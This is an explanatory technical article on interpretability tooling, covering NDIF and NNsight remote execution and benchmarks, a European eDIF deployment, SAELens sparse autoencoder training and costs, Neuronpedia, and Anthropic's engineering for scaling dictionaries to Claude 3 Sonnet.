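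No single GPU then has all of a layer's neurons. If a server split the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B evenly over eight GPUs, neuron 394 would be on the first GPU, neuron 5490 on the fourth and neuron 8929 on the fifth. When the run reaches a value that the intervention graph uses, NDIF records how the value is divided, gathers the pieces into a full tensor, applies the user's operations, and divides the result the same way again. The three-neuron edit therefore works unchanged, and the researcher doesn't need to know how many GPUs there are.

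After the run, shard 0 puts the saved values in a storage area and notifies the laptop, which downloads them into `result`. The rest of the script continues as if the model had run locally. The download can be large if the researcher saves more than they need. The code above saves a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary at every position of the prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring token inside the block, and saving only that, would reduce the download to a single number.

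Experiments with several runs can go in one request, called a session. In the Louvre and Colosseum experiment, for example, the activation saved from the first prompt can stay on the server until the second run uses it. Sessions can also include training. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that trains a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B for 50 passes over a small dataset and returns only the losses and the finished weights. The code keeps a setting from a smaller model, though. It gives the probe 4,096 inputs, the width of the 8-billion-parameter model, but the 405B model's residual stream has 16,384 numbers.

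### Many users, one copy of the model

On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher reserves whole machines and then has to load the weights, set up the software and keep the GPUs until the work is done, even while reading results and thinking. NDIF keeps the model loaded and gives users the GPUs only while their requests run, which may take less than a second.

Sharing a model is safe only if one user's experiment can't affect another's. Changes to activations exist only in the user's own graph, so the next request runs on the original model. Users can't alter the shared weights either, because NNsight gives them a copy of any parameter they use. NDIF also lets a model's developer decide who can use it. NNsight has to fetch a model's configuration from Hugging Face, so someone whom Meta hasn't approved for a Llama model can't send requests to it.

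In the system the paper describes, users take turns, and the model runs separately for each request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested this with up to 100 simulated users, who sent short prompts to Llama 3.1 8B on one 48 GB GPU and saved the output of a random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The team planned to combine prompts from several users into one batch, with each user's graph confined to its own rows. GPUs process a batch much faster than the same prompts one by one, so this should help a busy service considerably.

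Petals, an earlier open-source system, instead splits a large model among volunteers who each host some of its layers. The hidden states (the residual stream between layers) travel over the internet from one volunteer to the next. To intervene, a researcher receives the hidden states on their own computer, changes them and sends them on. This means no volunteer has to run a stranger's code, but it requires sending a lot of data. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, the residual stream at one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model comes to about 10 MB, which has to travel in both directions for every patch.

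Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared private installations of Petals and NDIF on a server with one Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU and a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two systems took about the same time for ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster for activation patching because it could compute the difference between two logits on the server and return only that difference.

### What the benchmarks measured

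The main benchmarks timed activation patching on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, using a batch of 32 prompts of the kind in which Mary gives a bottle of milk to John. When every library ran on this machine, NNsight was no faster at patching than the others. A batch on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and 0.332 with TransformerLens. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model, compared with 6.0 for NNsight, probably because the older TransformerLens converted all the weights first.

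The next test compared running NNsight on a researcher's own allocation with sending the same work to an NDIF server. The table gives some of the times, in seconds. OPT is an older family of open models from Meta. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of batches after which the researcher's own machine takes less total time, despite NDIF's saving in loading time.

| Model | Own machine, loading | Own machine, one batch | NDIF, setup | NDIF, one batch | Batches to break even |
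|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 114 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, but this is true only if loading time is counted. The patching itself was faster on the researcher's own machine for every model. A full sweep over layers and tokens needs hundreds of runs, so someone who already has four H100s would do better to load a 70-billion-parameter model once and keep it in memory. NDIF mainly helps people who don't have such a machine, or who want to try something quickly without reserving one.

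The benchmarks also stop at 70 billion parameters. Every model tested fits on the four-GPU machine, so the benchmarks include no timings for Llama 3.1 405B, the kind of model the team built the service for.

### From recorded graphs to running code

Because NNsight recorded experiments using placeholders, it had to supply its own version of every operation that a user might apply to one, including 217 basic tensor operations in PyTorch. Users also needed special replacements for ordinary Python loops and conditions, because a line such as "if this activation is above 5" can't be evaluated while the activation has no value.

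By version 0.6, the team had changed the mechanism. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, version 0.6.2 reads the source code of the `with` block, skips the block, and runs the code in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, its thread pauses until the model computes that output and a hook delivers it. The output is a real tensor, so the code can print, compare or change it like any other, and the model resumes when the code finishes.

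NNsight now requires code to access layers in the order the model runs them, which is stricter than the earlier rule against cycles. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2. The graph definition would have allowed this, since reading two values creates no cycle. Most people would write the lines in the right order anyway, but a loop over a list of layers now has to run in ascending order.

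NNsight 0.6.2 can also access values inside a module, which ordinary PyTorch hooks miss. Its `.source` attribute rewrites the module's code at runtime so that users can read or change values at every operation. In GPT-2's attention block, for example, they can access the result of the attention computation before the final matrix is applied. Users get much of the access that HookedTransformer provided, but don't have to reimplement the model.

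The new mechanism, which captures Python code, probably makes it harder to share a model safely. In the 2024 paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues criticised Garçon for running arbitrary code from its users, which they considered unsafe on a shared model. A graph made from a fixed list of operations limits what users can ask a server to do, but captured Python code has no such built-in limit, so a public service has to restrict it by other means.

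NNsight continues to change quickly. Release notes from January 2026 for version 0.5.14 mention a new status display for remote jobs, and by 23 November 2026 the library had reached version 0.8.4. The examples in NDIF's *nnsight* for that version load models through a class called `TransformersModel` instead of `LanguageModel`, and they treat the output of a GPT-2 layer as a plain tensor. In version 0.6.2 that output was a tuple, and users wrote `output[0]` to get the activations. On a plain tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. A script from early 2026 that sets `output[0][:]` to zero would still run, but it would switch off the layer for only the first prompt. Researchers who reuse old NNsight code should probably pin the version it was written for.

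### nnterp and Workbench

NNsight works with any PyTorch model because it keeps each model's own module names. As a result, an experiment has to refer to `model.transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2 but `model.model.layers[5]` in Llama. TransformerLens had solved this problem by using one set of names for all models. nnterp, a library built on NNsight, does the same for remote transformer models. According to NDIF, it also includes ready-made versions of three methods.

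The three techniques are steering, the logit lens, and the patchscope. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the Colosseum prompt, it would show the layer at which "Rome" first becomes the top prediction. The patchscope copies an activation into a different prompt, often one that asks the model to describe the activation in words.

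Workbench is a website where people can run experiments on NDIF's models without writing code. The team also intends it for teaching. Workbench and nnterp both depend on NNsight, so any improvement in how NNsight handles large models should also reach their users.

### What NDIF can hold

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service uses Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight servers with eight H200s each and 100 servers with four A40s each. Those figures are for all of Delta, so they are an upper limit on what NDIF can use there.

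A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 TB of memory, and one with four A40s has 192 GB. Llama 3.1 405B therefore fits on a single H200 server, with room left for perhaps one 70-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't fit on an A40 server. A one-trillion-parameter model would need two H200 servers. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described Llama 3.1 405B as the most capable open-weight model. Two years later, the largest open model, Kimi K3, has about seven times as many parameters and would need most of the eight H200 servers, or two if each parameter took only four bits.

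The choice of models is also limited, though less than it used to be. The service originally offered a fixed selection that was always loaded. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to pilot "hot-swapping", in which the service loads a model when somebody requests it, and announced that users would eventually be able to deploy any model on Hugging Face. NDIF's page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now offers deployment on demand, including for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. Its four examples are Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Loading on demand brings back some of the waiting that NDIF was built to avoid, and a very large model may have to wait until another is unloaded.

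Access to NDIF is free, but only for research and teaching, and users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone may use NNsight, and the server software is also open source, so groups outside the US can set up their own service.

### A European copy on eight GPUs

Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe such a service in *eDIF*. In May and June 2025, they installed NDIF's software on one server with eight 48 GB RTX A6000 GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They admitted 16 researchers from seven European countries, out of 29 who applied.

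The team loaded three models, which together used all eight of the server's GPUs. GPT-2 small took one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned by the Chinese company DeepSeek took two, and the 70-billion-parameter version took five. The software couldn't put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 small took up a whole 48 GB GPU although its weights need only a quarter of a gigabyte. They also had to find by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

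Use grew to more than 700 requests on the busiest day. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some models spread over several GPUs crashed when an experiment accessed shared weights. Participants' most concrete complaint was about downloads, which took up to 30 minutes when they saved a lot of activations. They asked for functions that would do more work on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and training a probe on them in one request. NNsight's sessions are meant for this kind of work, so part of the problem may have been that new users didn't know about them.

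Survey respondents rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and many preferred NNsight to TransformerLens because it could run experiments remotely. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time. However, few participants gave feedback, and people who had asked for free GPUs were likely to be pleased with them.

Users worked mainly with GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, both of which they could have run on a single GPU of their own, and only occasionally with the 70-billion-parameter model. The study was short, and many people may have been testing their code on small models first, as NDIF recommends. Even so, most of the research didn't immediately move to the large model when it became available.

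Heithoff and colleagues also tried to move the service to a supercomputer in Erlangen with AMD GPUs. The model code needed only small changes, because PyTorch hides most of the differences between AMD and Nvidia. The way academic supercomputers operate caused more trouble. NDIF's software uses Docker containers, which the centre didn't allow for security reasons, so the team had to rewrite much of the setup for another system. The centre also gave out GPUs only for limited periods, but NDIF has to run all the time to keep models loaded for users. Other universities with plenty of GPUs would probably meet the same obstacles.

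### Use on the largest models, and closed weights

NDIF's capabilities are better documented than what researchers have found by using it on very large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the early testers of a pilot programme with Llama 3.1 405B. *NDIF*, a conference poster from Northeastern University, lists research on how models represent concepts in several languages, reason about other people's beliefs, and process sentences. The abstract gives no model sizes, so it doesn't show how much of this work needed a model of 70 billion parameters or more. The survey in the 2024 paper found that interpretability research mostly used much weaker models than the best open ones. A comparable count of papers published since NDIF opened would be the clearest test of whether it has changed that.

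NDIF's design could in principle extend to production models. Bau suggested in his memo that companies might let a neutral organisation host a closed model, so that outsiders could study its activations without receiving the weights. Researchers who do their analysis on the server need to download very little, so the host could limit total downloads enough that copying the weights through the interface would take months or years. At 10 GB a day across all users, for example, copying the 2 TB of a one-trillion-parameter model would take 200 days, giving the host plenty of time to notice.

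Companies would also have to accept that outsiders could see and publish what happens inside their models, which a limit on downloads does not prevent. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues invited commercial providers to adopt the approach, but NDIF still serves only open-weight models.

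## SAELens: training and sharing sparse autoencoders on one machine

TransformerLens and NNsight give researchers raw activation vectors. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders on those vectors and can load autoencoders that other people have trained.

SAELens grew out of work on GPT-2 small. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist, was on a training programme for alignment researchers, where Neel Nanda was one of his two mentors. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) presented twelve autoencoders, one for the residual stream at each layer. Bloom took his method for mixing activations from Nanda and several training tricks from Anthropic, so the recipe, like the interface of TransformerLens, came partly from a laboratory. He described his code as "pretty crazy right now", and turned it into SAELens with Curt Tigges, Anthony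 Duong and David Chanin.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Bloom's autoencoders have the classic design. The encoder turns an activation $x$, here 768 numbers, into a much longer list of latent values $f(x)$, here 24,576 of them. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

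Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the activation matches one latent, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how good the match must be for the latent to turn on. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent can be off. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in the dictionary. If only latents 10 and 500 are on, with values 3 and 1.5, the reconstruction is 3 times latent 10's direction plus 1.5 times latent 500's direction, plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$.

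Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimize a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the value of each active latent, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents for each token, and people could interpret few of them. The directions also need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise the network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction.

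The penalty also makes a latent's value too small, however well the latent fits the activation. Suppose one latent should have the value $a$ and nothing else is active. If its actual value is $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$.

For this and other reasons, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* lists the L1 design as a legacy option and recommends two newer ones, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps only the largest latent values in each training batch. With an average of 100 latents per token and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the top 409,600 values across the batch, so an easy token might use 20 latents and a difficult one 200. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold.

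### A training run

In the current version of the library, a run similar to Bloom's for layer 8 of GPT-2 small needs roughly this configuration:

```python
cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gpt2-small",
    hook_name="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre",
    dataset_path="Skylion007/openwebtext",
    streaming=True,
    context_size=128,
    training_tokens=300_000_000,
    sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(k=65, d_in=768, d_sae=24_576),
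)
LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
```

The first two lines set the model and the hook point, which is given by its TransformerLens name. Among other changes to the weights, TransformerLens centres the matrices that write to the residual stream when it loads a model. SAELens's developers suggest turning this centring off. A dictionary trained on centred activations might fit the original model's activations poorly.

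The library then streams text from Hugging Face, so training can start without a long download. It cuts the text into 128-token pieces, runs the model on them, and copies the residual stream at the hook point into a buffer. Bloom's buffer held about 500,000 tokens, which takes 0.77 GB at two bytes per number.

Next, the library shuffles the buffer. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so a batch taken from one news story would push the dictionary towards that story's subject. Shuffling spreads each text over many batches. In Bloom's run of 300 million tokens, the library refilled and reshuffled the buffer whenever training had used half of it, about 1,200 times in total.

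For each batch, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations and computes the loss, and the Adam optimizer updates the autoencoder's weights. The language model's weights don't change. The library discards used activations, so the run never needs to store more than the buffer holds.

Bloom's earlier runs, with about 50,000 latents and a billion tokens, took 20 hours and cost around $10 on one A6000 GPU. The new runs took three hours. He credited better training methods, but the new runs also had half as many latents and 30 percent as many tokens. Those two reductions alone would cut the computation by a factor of 6.7, which is almost exactly the speedup he got, so the better methods could help only by making smaller, shorter runs good enough.

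### Dead latents

A dead latent never activates on any text. ReLU outputs zero for it on every token, and the slope of ReLU is also zero there, so the latent gets no gradient during training and usually can't recover. Training a dictionary of a given size takes the same amount of compute whether half its latents are dead or all of them work.

Lowering the sparsity penalty keeps more latents alive but tends to produce dense ones, which activate on more than 1% of tokens. Dense latents improve the reconstruction a lot, but they rarely have a readable meaning. Bloom therefore looked at a histogram of how often each latent activates. In a good dictionary, most latents activate about once every 1,000 to 100,000 tokens.

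One remedy is to resample dead latents, giving them new random weights partway through training. Bloom found this slow because the loss jumps each time and takes a while to settle. Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training also keeps latents alive. Initializing $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the geometric median of a sample of activations seems to do so too. The median serves as a typical activation, so the latents only have to account for how a token's activation differs from it.

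Anthropic had suggested another remedy, ghost gradients, which adds a loss term that pushes dead latents towards whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This term replaces ReLU with an exponential, because $e^z$ still has a slope when the latent's input $z$ is negative. Bloom's code mistakenly computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$, which equals 1 for every negative $z$, so the encoder again got no gradient in that case.

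A reader spotted the bug within a day of publication. Bloom ran new experiments and concluded that the dictionaries were still quite good. The later layers had few dead latents mainly because he had halved the dictionary size, which had also hidden the bug. He also found that ghost gradients do help when implemented correctly.

### Checking a dictionary

Researchers usually check three numbers after training. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures:

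$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. For the third number, they splice the reconstruction into the language model in place of the real activation, let the later layers run as usual, and see how much the model's own prediction loss rises. The table gives some of Bloom's results.

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Live latents | Model's loss with reconstruction |
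|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 86% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 98% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 65 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |
| Unmodified model | – | – | – | 3.3 |

At layer 11, the dictionary captures 93 percent of the variance, but the loss rises by about 0.27. On average, the model gives the correct next token only about 76 percent of the probability it did before ($e^{-0.27}$). A small part of an activation can strongly affect the layers that use it, so a dictionary can explain more variance than another and still give a higher loss. This happens at layer 11 compared with layer 10, and at layer 3 compared with layer 4.

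L0 rises through most of the network partly because Bloom used the same $\lambda$ for every layer. If activations are twice as large, the squared error becomes four times as large but the sparsity penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half as much weight relative to the error. Activations get larger in later layers, and their size also differs between models. Bloom expected to keep the same architecture for another model, except perhaps the dictionary size, but to retune $\lambda$, the learning rate and the number of tokens. SAELens can now rescale activations before training, which should make settings easier to reuse.

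None of these numbers measures whether the latents match the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a partial answer called SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from about 16,000 known features so that researchers can check which of them an autoencoder recovers. The design that performs best on artificial data may not be the best one for a language model.

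### Costs on a wider model

SAELens can also save all the activations to disk before training. Researchers can then try many settings without running the language model again, but the files are large. At two bytes per number, they take

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{width} \times \text{sites} \times \text{tokens}$$

A site is one hook point, such as the residual stream at one layer. Storing GPT-2 small's activations at one site for a billion tokens takes 2 bytes × 768 numbers × 1 site × 1,000,000,000 tokens, or about 1.5 TB, which fits on a single consumer disk. The table shows the same calculation for a model with the shape of Llama-2 70B, which has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. It also estimates the size of the dictionary, assuming 32 latents for each number in the activation, as in Bloom's.

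| Cost | GPT-2 small | Width 8,192, 80 layers | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer of 500,000 tokens | 0.77 GB | 8.2 GB | width |
| A billion tokens, one site | 1.5 TB | 16.4 TB | width × tokens |
| A billion tokens, every layer | 18 TB | 1,311 TB | width × layers × tokens |
| Parameters in one dictionary | 38 million | 4.3 billion | width squared |
| Memory to train one dictionary | 0.6 GB | 69 GB | width squared |

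The last row assumes 16 bytes per parameter. SAELens' developers find that autoencoders often train badly with 16-bit weights, so each weight needs four bytes. Adam needs another twelve, four each for the gradient and two running averages.

Storage for one site is about 11 times as large on the wider model, which is inconvenient but still manageable. Saving every layer takes more than a petabyte, and just shuffling that much data takes substantial engineering work. The dictionary grows the most, by a factor of 114, because it has more directions and each direction has more components to match the wider activation. Training one dictionary would nearly fill an 80 GB GPU, leaving no room for the language model.

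Streaming avoids the disk problem, so a run on the wider model needs only the 8.2 GB buffer. The README of a leaner training library on GitHub presents this as its advantage over SAELens, although saving to disk is optional in SAELens. But with streaming, every new run has to compute the activations again. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so running a billion tokens through all of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 100 hours on an H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed. Comparing ten values of $\lambda$ would require either repeating that computation for each value or saving the activations to 16 TB of disk space.

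### The library's current state

Version 6.0.0 of SAELens came out on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*. It separated the code that trains autoencoders from the code that runs language models, and dropped many old options because new users found the number of settings daunting. By 1 May 2026 the library had reached version 6.43.0, with about 18,000 downloads a week, according to DepScope's *sae-lens*. Further releases have probably followed, since Neuronpedia reported a surge of outside contributions that July.

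SAELens 6.43.0 still installs TransformerLens, and the developers recommend using the two together. For models that TransformerLens doesn't support or that need too much memory with it, a single setting makes SAELens load the model through Hugging Face's library instead. The researcher then writes the hook point as, for example, `transformer.h.1` instead of `blocks.1.hook_resid_post`.

A trained autoencoder depends even less on TransformerLens. It is an ordinary PyTorch module that accepts any tensor of the right width, so SAELens also works with activations from NNsight or plain PyTorch hooks. This part of the code carries over to large models unchanged, because encoding a vector takes the same few lines however many GPUs the model that produced it ran on.

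SAELens' developers write that a single A100 GPU can usually train a decent autoencoder for a real language model in hours, but their example is one that Bloom trained for Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Because its configuration file was saved, that autoencoder is the strongest public evidence of what the training code has handled. Chanin, who now develops the library, has also published an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for a 7-billion-parameter model in *Qwen2.5 7B IT SAE*, and he most likely trained it with SAELens. By the estimate above, training that autoencoder takes about 7.5 GB of memory and the model takes another 15 GB, so one large GPU would be enough.

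Larger dictionaries in SAELens' format are weaker evidence, because anyone can convert a finished dictionary to that format. The same is true of smaller ones, such as those for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, which are packaged for SAELens.

### Loading other people's dictionaries

SAELens keeps a registry of pretrained dictionaries. Each entry has a release name, an identifier within the release, and the location of the weights on Hugging Face. A researcher passes the first two to the `from_pretrained` function, which downloads the dictionary and sets it up. The example in SAELens' documentation is a Gemma Scope dictionary from Google DeepMind, with about 16,000 latents, for layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For dictionaries in other formats, a small loader renames and reshapes the weights to match SAELens' own classes,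 much as the early TransformerLens did with whole language models. Dictionaries that researchers trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face can be loaded by repository name, without a registry entry.

The registry covers much larger models than the documented training runs do. SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* lists two sets of dictionaries that Alibaba's Qwen team made for its 27-billion-parameter model. Each set has one dictionary for each of the model's 64 layers, and each dictionary has 81,920 latents. The model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so one dictionary has about 0.84 billion parameters and a full set has 54 billion, twice as many as the model. A researcher who wants to study one layer can load just that layer's dictionary, which takes less than 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, instead of training one.

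To run experiments with a loaded dictionary, researchers can attach it to a TransformerLens model with the HookedSAETransformer class. The developers moved this class from TransformerLens into SAELens, according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog. It makes each latent available at a hook point, so the patching and ablation code from earlier experiments also works on latents. An option adds the reconstruction error back after the decoder, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until someone changes a latent. Any effect then comes from that change and not from a poor reconstruction.

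### Neuronpedia: a page for every latent

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin runs, gives each one a dashboard showing the texts that activate it most strongly, the most similar latents and an explanation written by a language model. Visitors can browse the 24,576 latents in Bloom's first-layer dictionary from the *0-RES-JB* page. They can enter their own text to see which latents it activates, or filter out dense latents. On many models, they can also use a latent to steer the model's output.

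The automatic explanations aren't always reliable. Two OpenAI models both explained latent 92 in Bloom's layer 6 as responding to software releases. For latent 4530 in the same layer, one model's explanation was mentions of upcoming releases or versions in technical texts, and the other's was the word "the". Both could be partly right if the latent activates on "the" in announcements of new versions. Bloom had warned that dashboards built from the strongest examples can mislead, because a latent may respond to something else when it activates more weakly.

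Few people could check such labels by hand at Neuronpedia's current size. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) counted more than 64 million latents for the Gemma 3 models alone. They also noted that Neuronpedia and SAELens now belong to the same organization, Decode. Lin (2025) released Neuronpedia's code and 4 TB of data in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. The dashboards also work for units that don't come from a dictionary. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models in November 2026.

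For a time, the largest model on the site was Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia announced in November 2025 in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Goodfire's researchers made its dictionary, for layer 50, starting from a recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024. Neuronpedia ran the model and generated the pages. At launch, the service accepted up to four prompts per request, each of at most 256 tokens.

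The dashboards carried over to larger models, but the software that runs those models for visitors had to change. By January 2026 the site was using NNsight for Llama 3.3 70B and several smaller models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) then announced a replacement that Lin's team had built from scratch on vLLM, software for serving a model to many users at once. Interp-engine can read and change activations at 34 points, which are named consistently across architectures, as in TransformerLens. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese open model, it processed over 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's library. Lin's team checked its outputs on more than 50 models against those of other interpretability tools and found several errors in the other tools.

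## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: what had to be rebuilt

In early 2024, Bloom could train a dictionary for GPT-2 small in three hours on one GPU. Anthropic and OpenAI were already applying the same technique to production models, and they published their results that May and June. Their autoencoders looked much like the ones SAELens trains, and the design came from research on very small models. The two companies mostly had to add engineering, first for the amount of data and then for the size of the dictionaries.

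### A one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) began with about the simplest language model that contains an MLP. It had one layer, 512 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 128 numbers, and roughly 200,000 parameters, not counting the token tables. Even in this model, single neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

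Bricken and colleagues also tried to get readable units by training models whose neurons rarely activated together, but the neurons still mixed unrelated concepts. They tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms too, which search for the best combination of directions for each activation separately. An autoencoder is weaker because its encoder has to find the latents in a single step. The team preferred it because it can handle very large datasets, and because a stronger algorithm might find structure in the activations that the language model itself can't use.

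The team ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. They trained each dictionary on just over 8 billion of these, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the team mainly studied one with 4,096. More data made the latents look sharper, and repeating data made the results worse, so a good dictionary needed a lot of activations even for a tiny model.

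The recipe also included a procedure for reviving dead latents. Four times during the first 100,000 steps, the team checked for latents that hadn't activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They set the length of its encoder weights to a fifth of the average so that it would activate weakly at first.

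Nanda independently replicated the research on an open one-layer model and found that many of the latents were interpretable. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and training code that he described as very rough.

Bricken and colleagues expected that applying sparse autoencoders to larger models would take a lot of compute. They calculated that an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide would need about 20 billion autoencoder parameters. Learning rare concepts might also require a large part of the model's training text, so training the autoencoder could take more compute than training the model. They remained optimistic, partly because the remaining problem looked like one of engineering and scale, which the big laboratories are good at.

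### Shuffling 100 terabytes

The engineering problems had already started with the one-layer model, which was small enough for a phone. Anthropic's 2024 post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* puts the training data at the time of the one-layer paper at 100 TB, made up of 100 billion vectors of 1 KB each (512 numbers at two bytes each). The paper's own 10 billion vectors would fill only 10 TB, so the larger figure may include data for other experiments. Either amount is far more than a GPU could hold.

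SAELens shuffles activations in a buffer of about half a million tokens at a time, but Anthropic shuffled the entire dataset. This was trivial while the data fit on one GPU. When it no longer did, the team wrote a quick replacement that picked a random order for all the activations and divided the output among many jobs. Each job read through the whole dataset and kept only the activations in its share.

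Shuffling the data took hours at first and later days. If each job can hold 100 GB in memory, a 100 TB dataset needs 1,000 jobs, and each job reads the whole dataset, for a total of 100 petabytes. At 1 GB per second, a single job would need 28 hours just to read the data.

The team then found a blog post about distributed shuffling and extended its method to several passes. With the same 100 TB and the same memory, it works like this:

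1. Each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 GB, shuffles it in memory and deals it out into 100 files of 1 GB.
2. The first file from every job goes into one group, the second file into another, and so on. This makes 100 groups of 1 TB, each a random sample of the whole dataset. A group is still too big for memory, so ten jobs read 100 GB of it apiece, shuffle that and again deal it out into 100 files. The result is 100 smaller groups of 10 GB for each large one.
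3. A group of 10 GB fits in memory, so one job can shuffle it and write it out in its final order.

The jobs read every vector three times, or 300 TB in total, about 330 times less than before. The next table shows how the difference depends on dataset size.

| Dataset | Jobs that each hold 100 GB | Total read if every job reads everything | Passes | Total read with several passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
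| 10 TB | 100 | 1 PB | 2 | 20 TB |
| 100 TB | 1,000 | 100 PB | 3 | 300 TB |
| 1 PB | 10,000 | 10,000 PB | 3 | 3 PB |

In the older method, doubling the data doubles both the number of jobs and the amount each job reads, so the total amount read quadruples. The newer method needs one more pass each time the data grows a hundredfold.

Anthropic's researchers point out that distributed shuffling isn't a new problem. They had put off solving it properly because many research ideas fail, and they don't invest much in infrastructure until an idea works. No interpretability library for small models would have helped, since none had been written for data on this scale.

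### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from the one-layer model to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, but the company hasn't published its size.

Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer instead of on MLP neurons. The residual stream is narrower, so the autoencoder needs less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it can contain in one place a concept that the model computes across several layers. The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected it to hold the most abstract concepts.

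The autoencoder barely changed, keeping the ReLU and the L1 penalty on active latents. The penalty now multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector, so these vectors no longer had to have length 1. Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the activations to a standard size before training, which let them use the same penalty strength, 5, for all three dictionaries.

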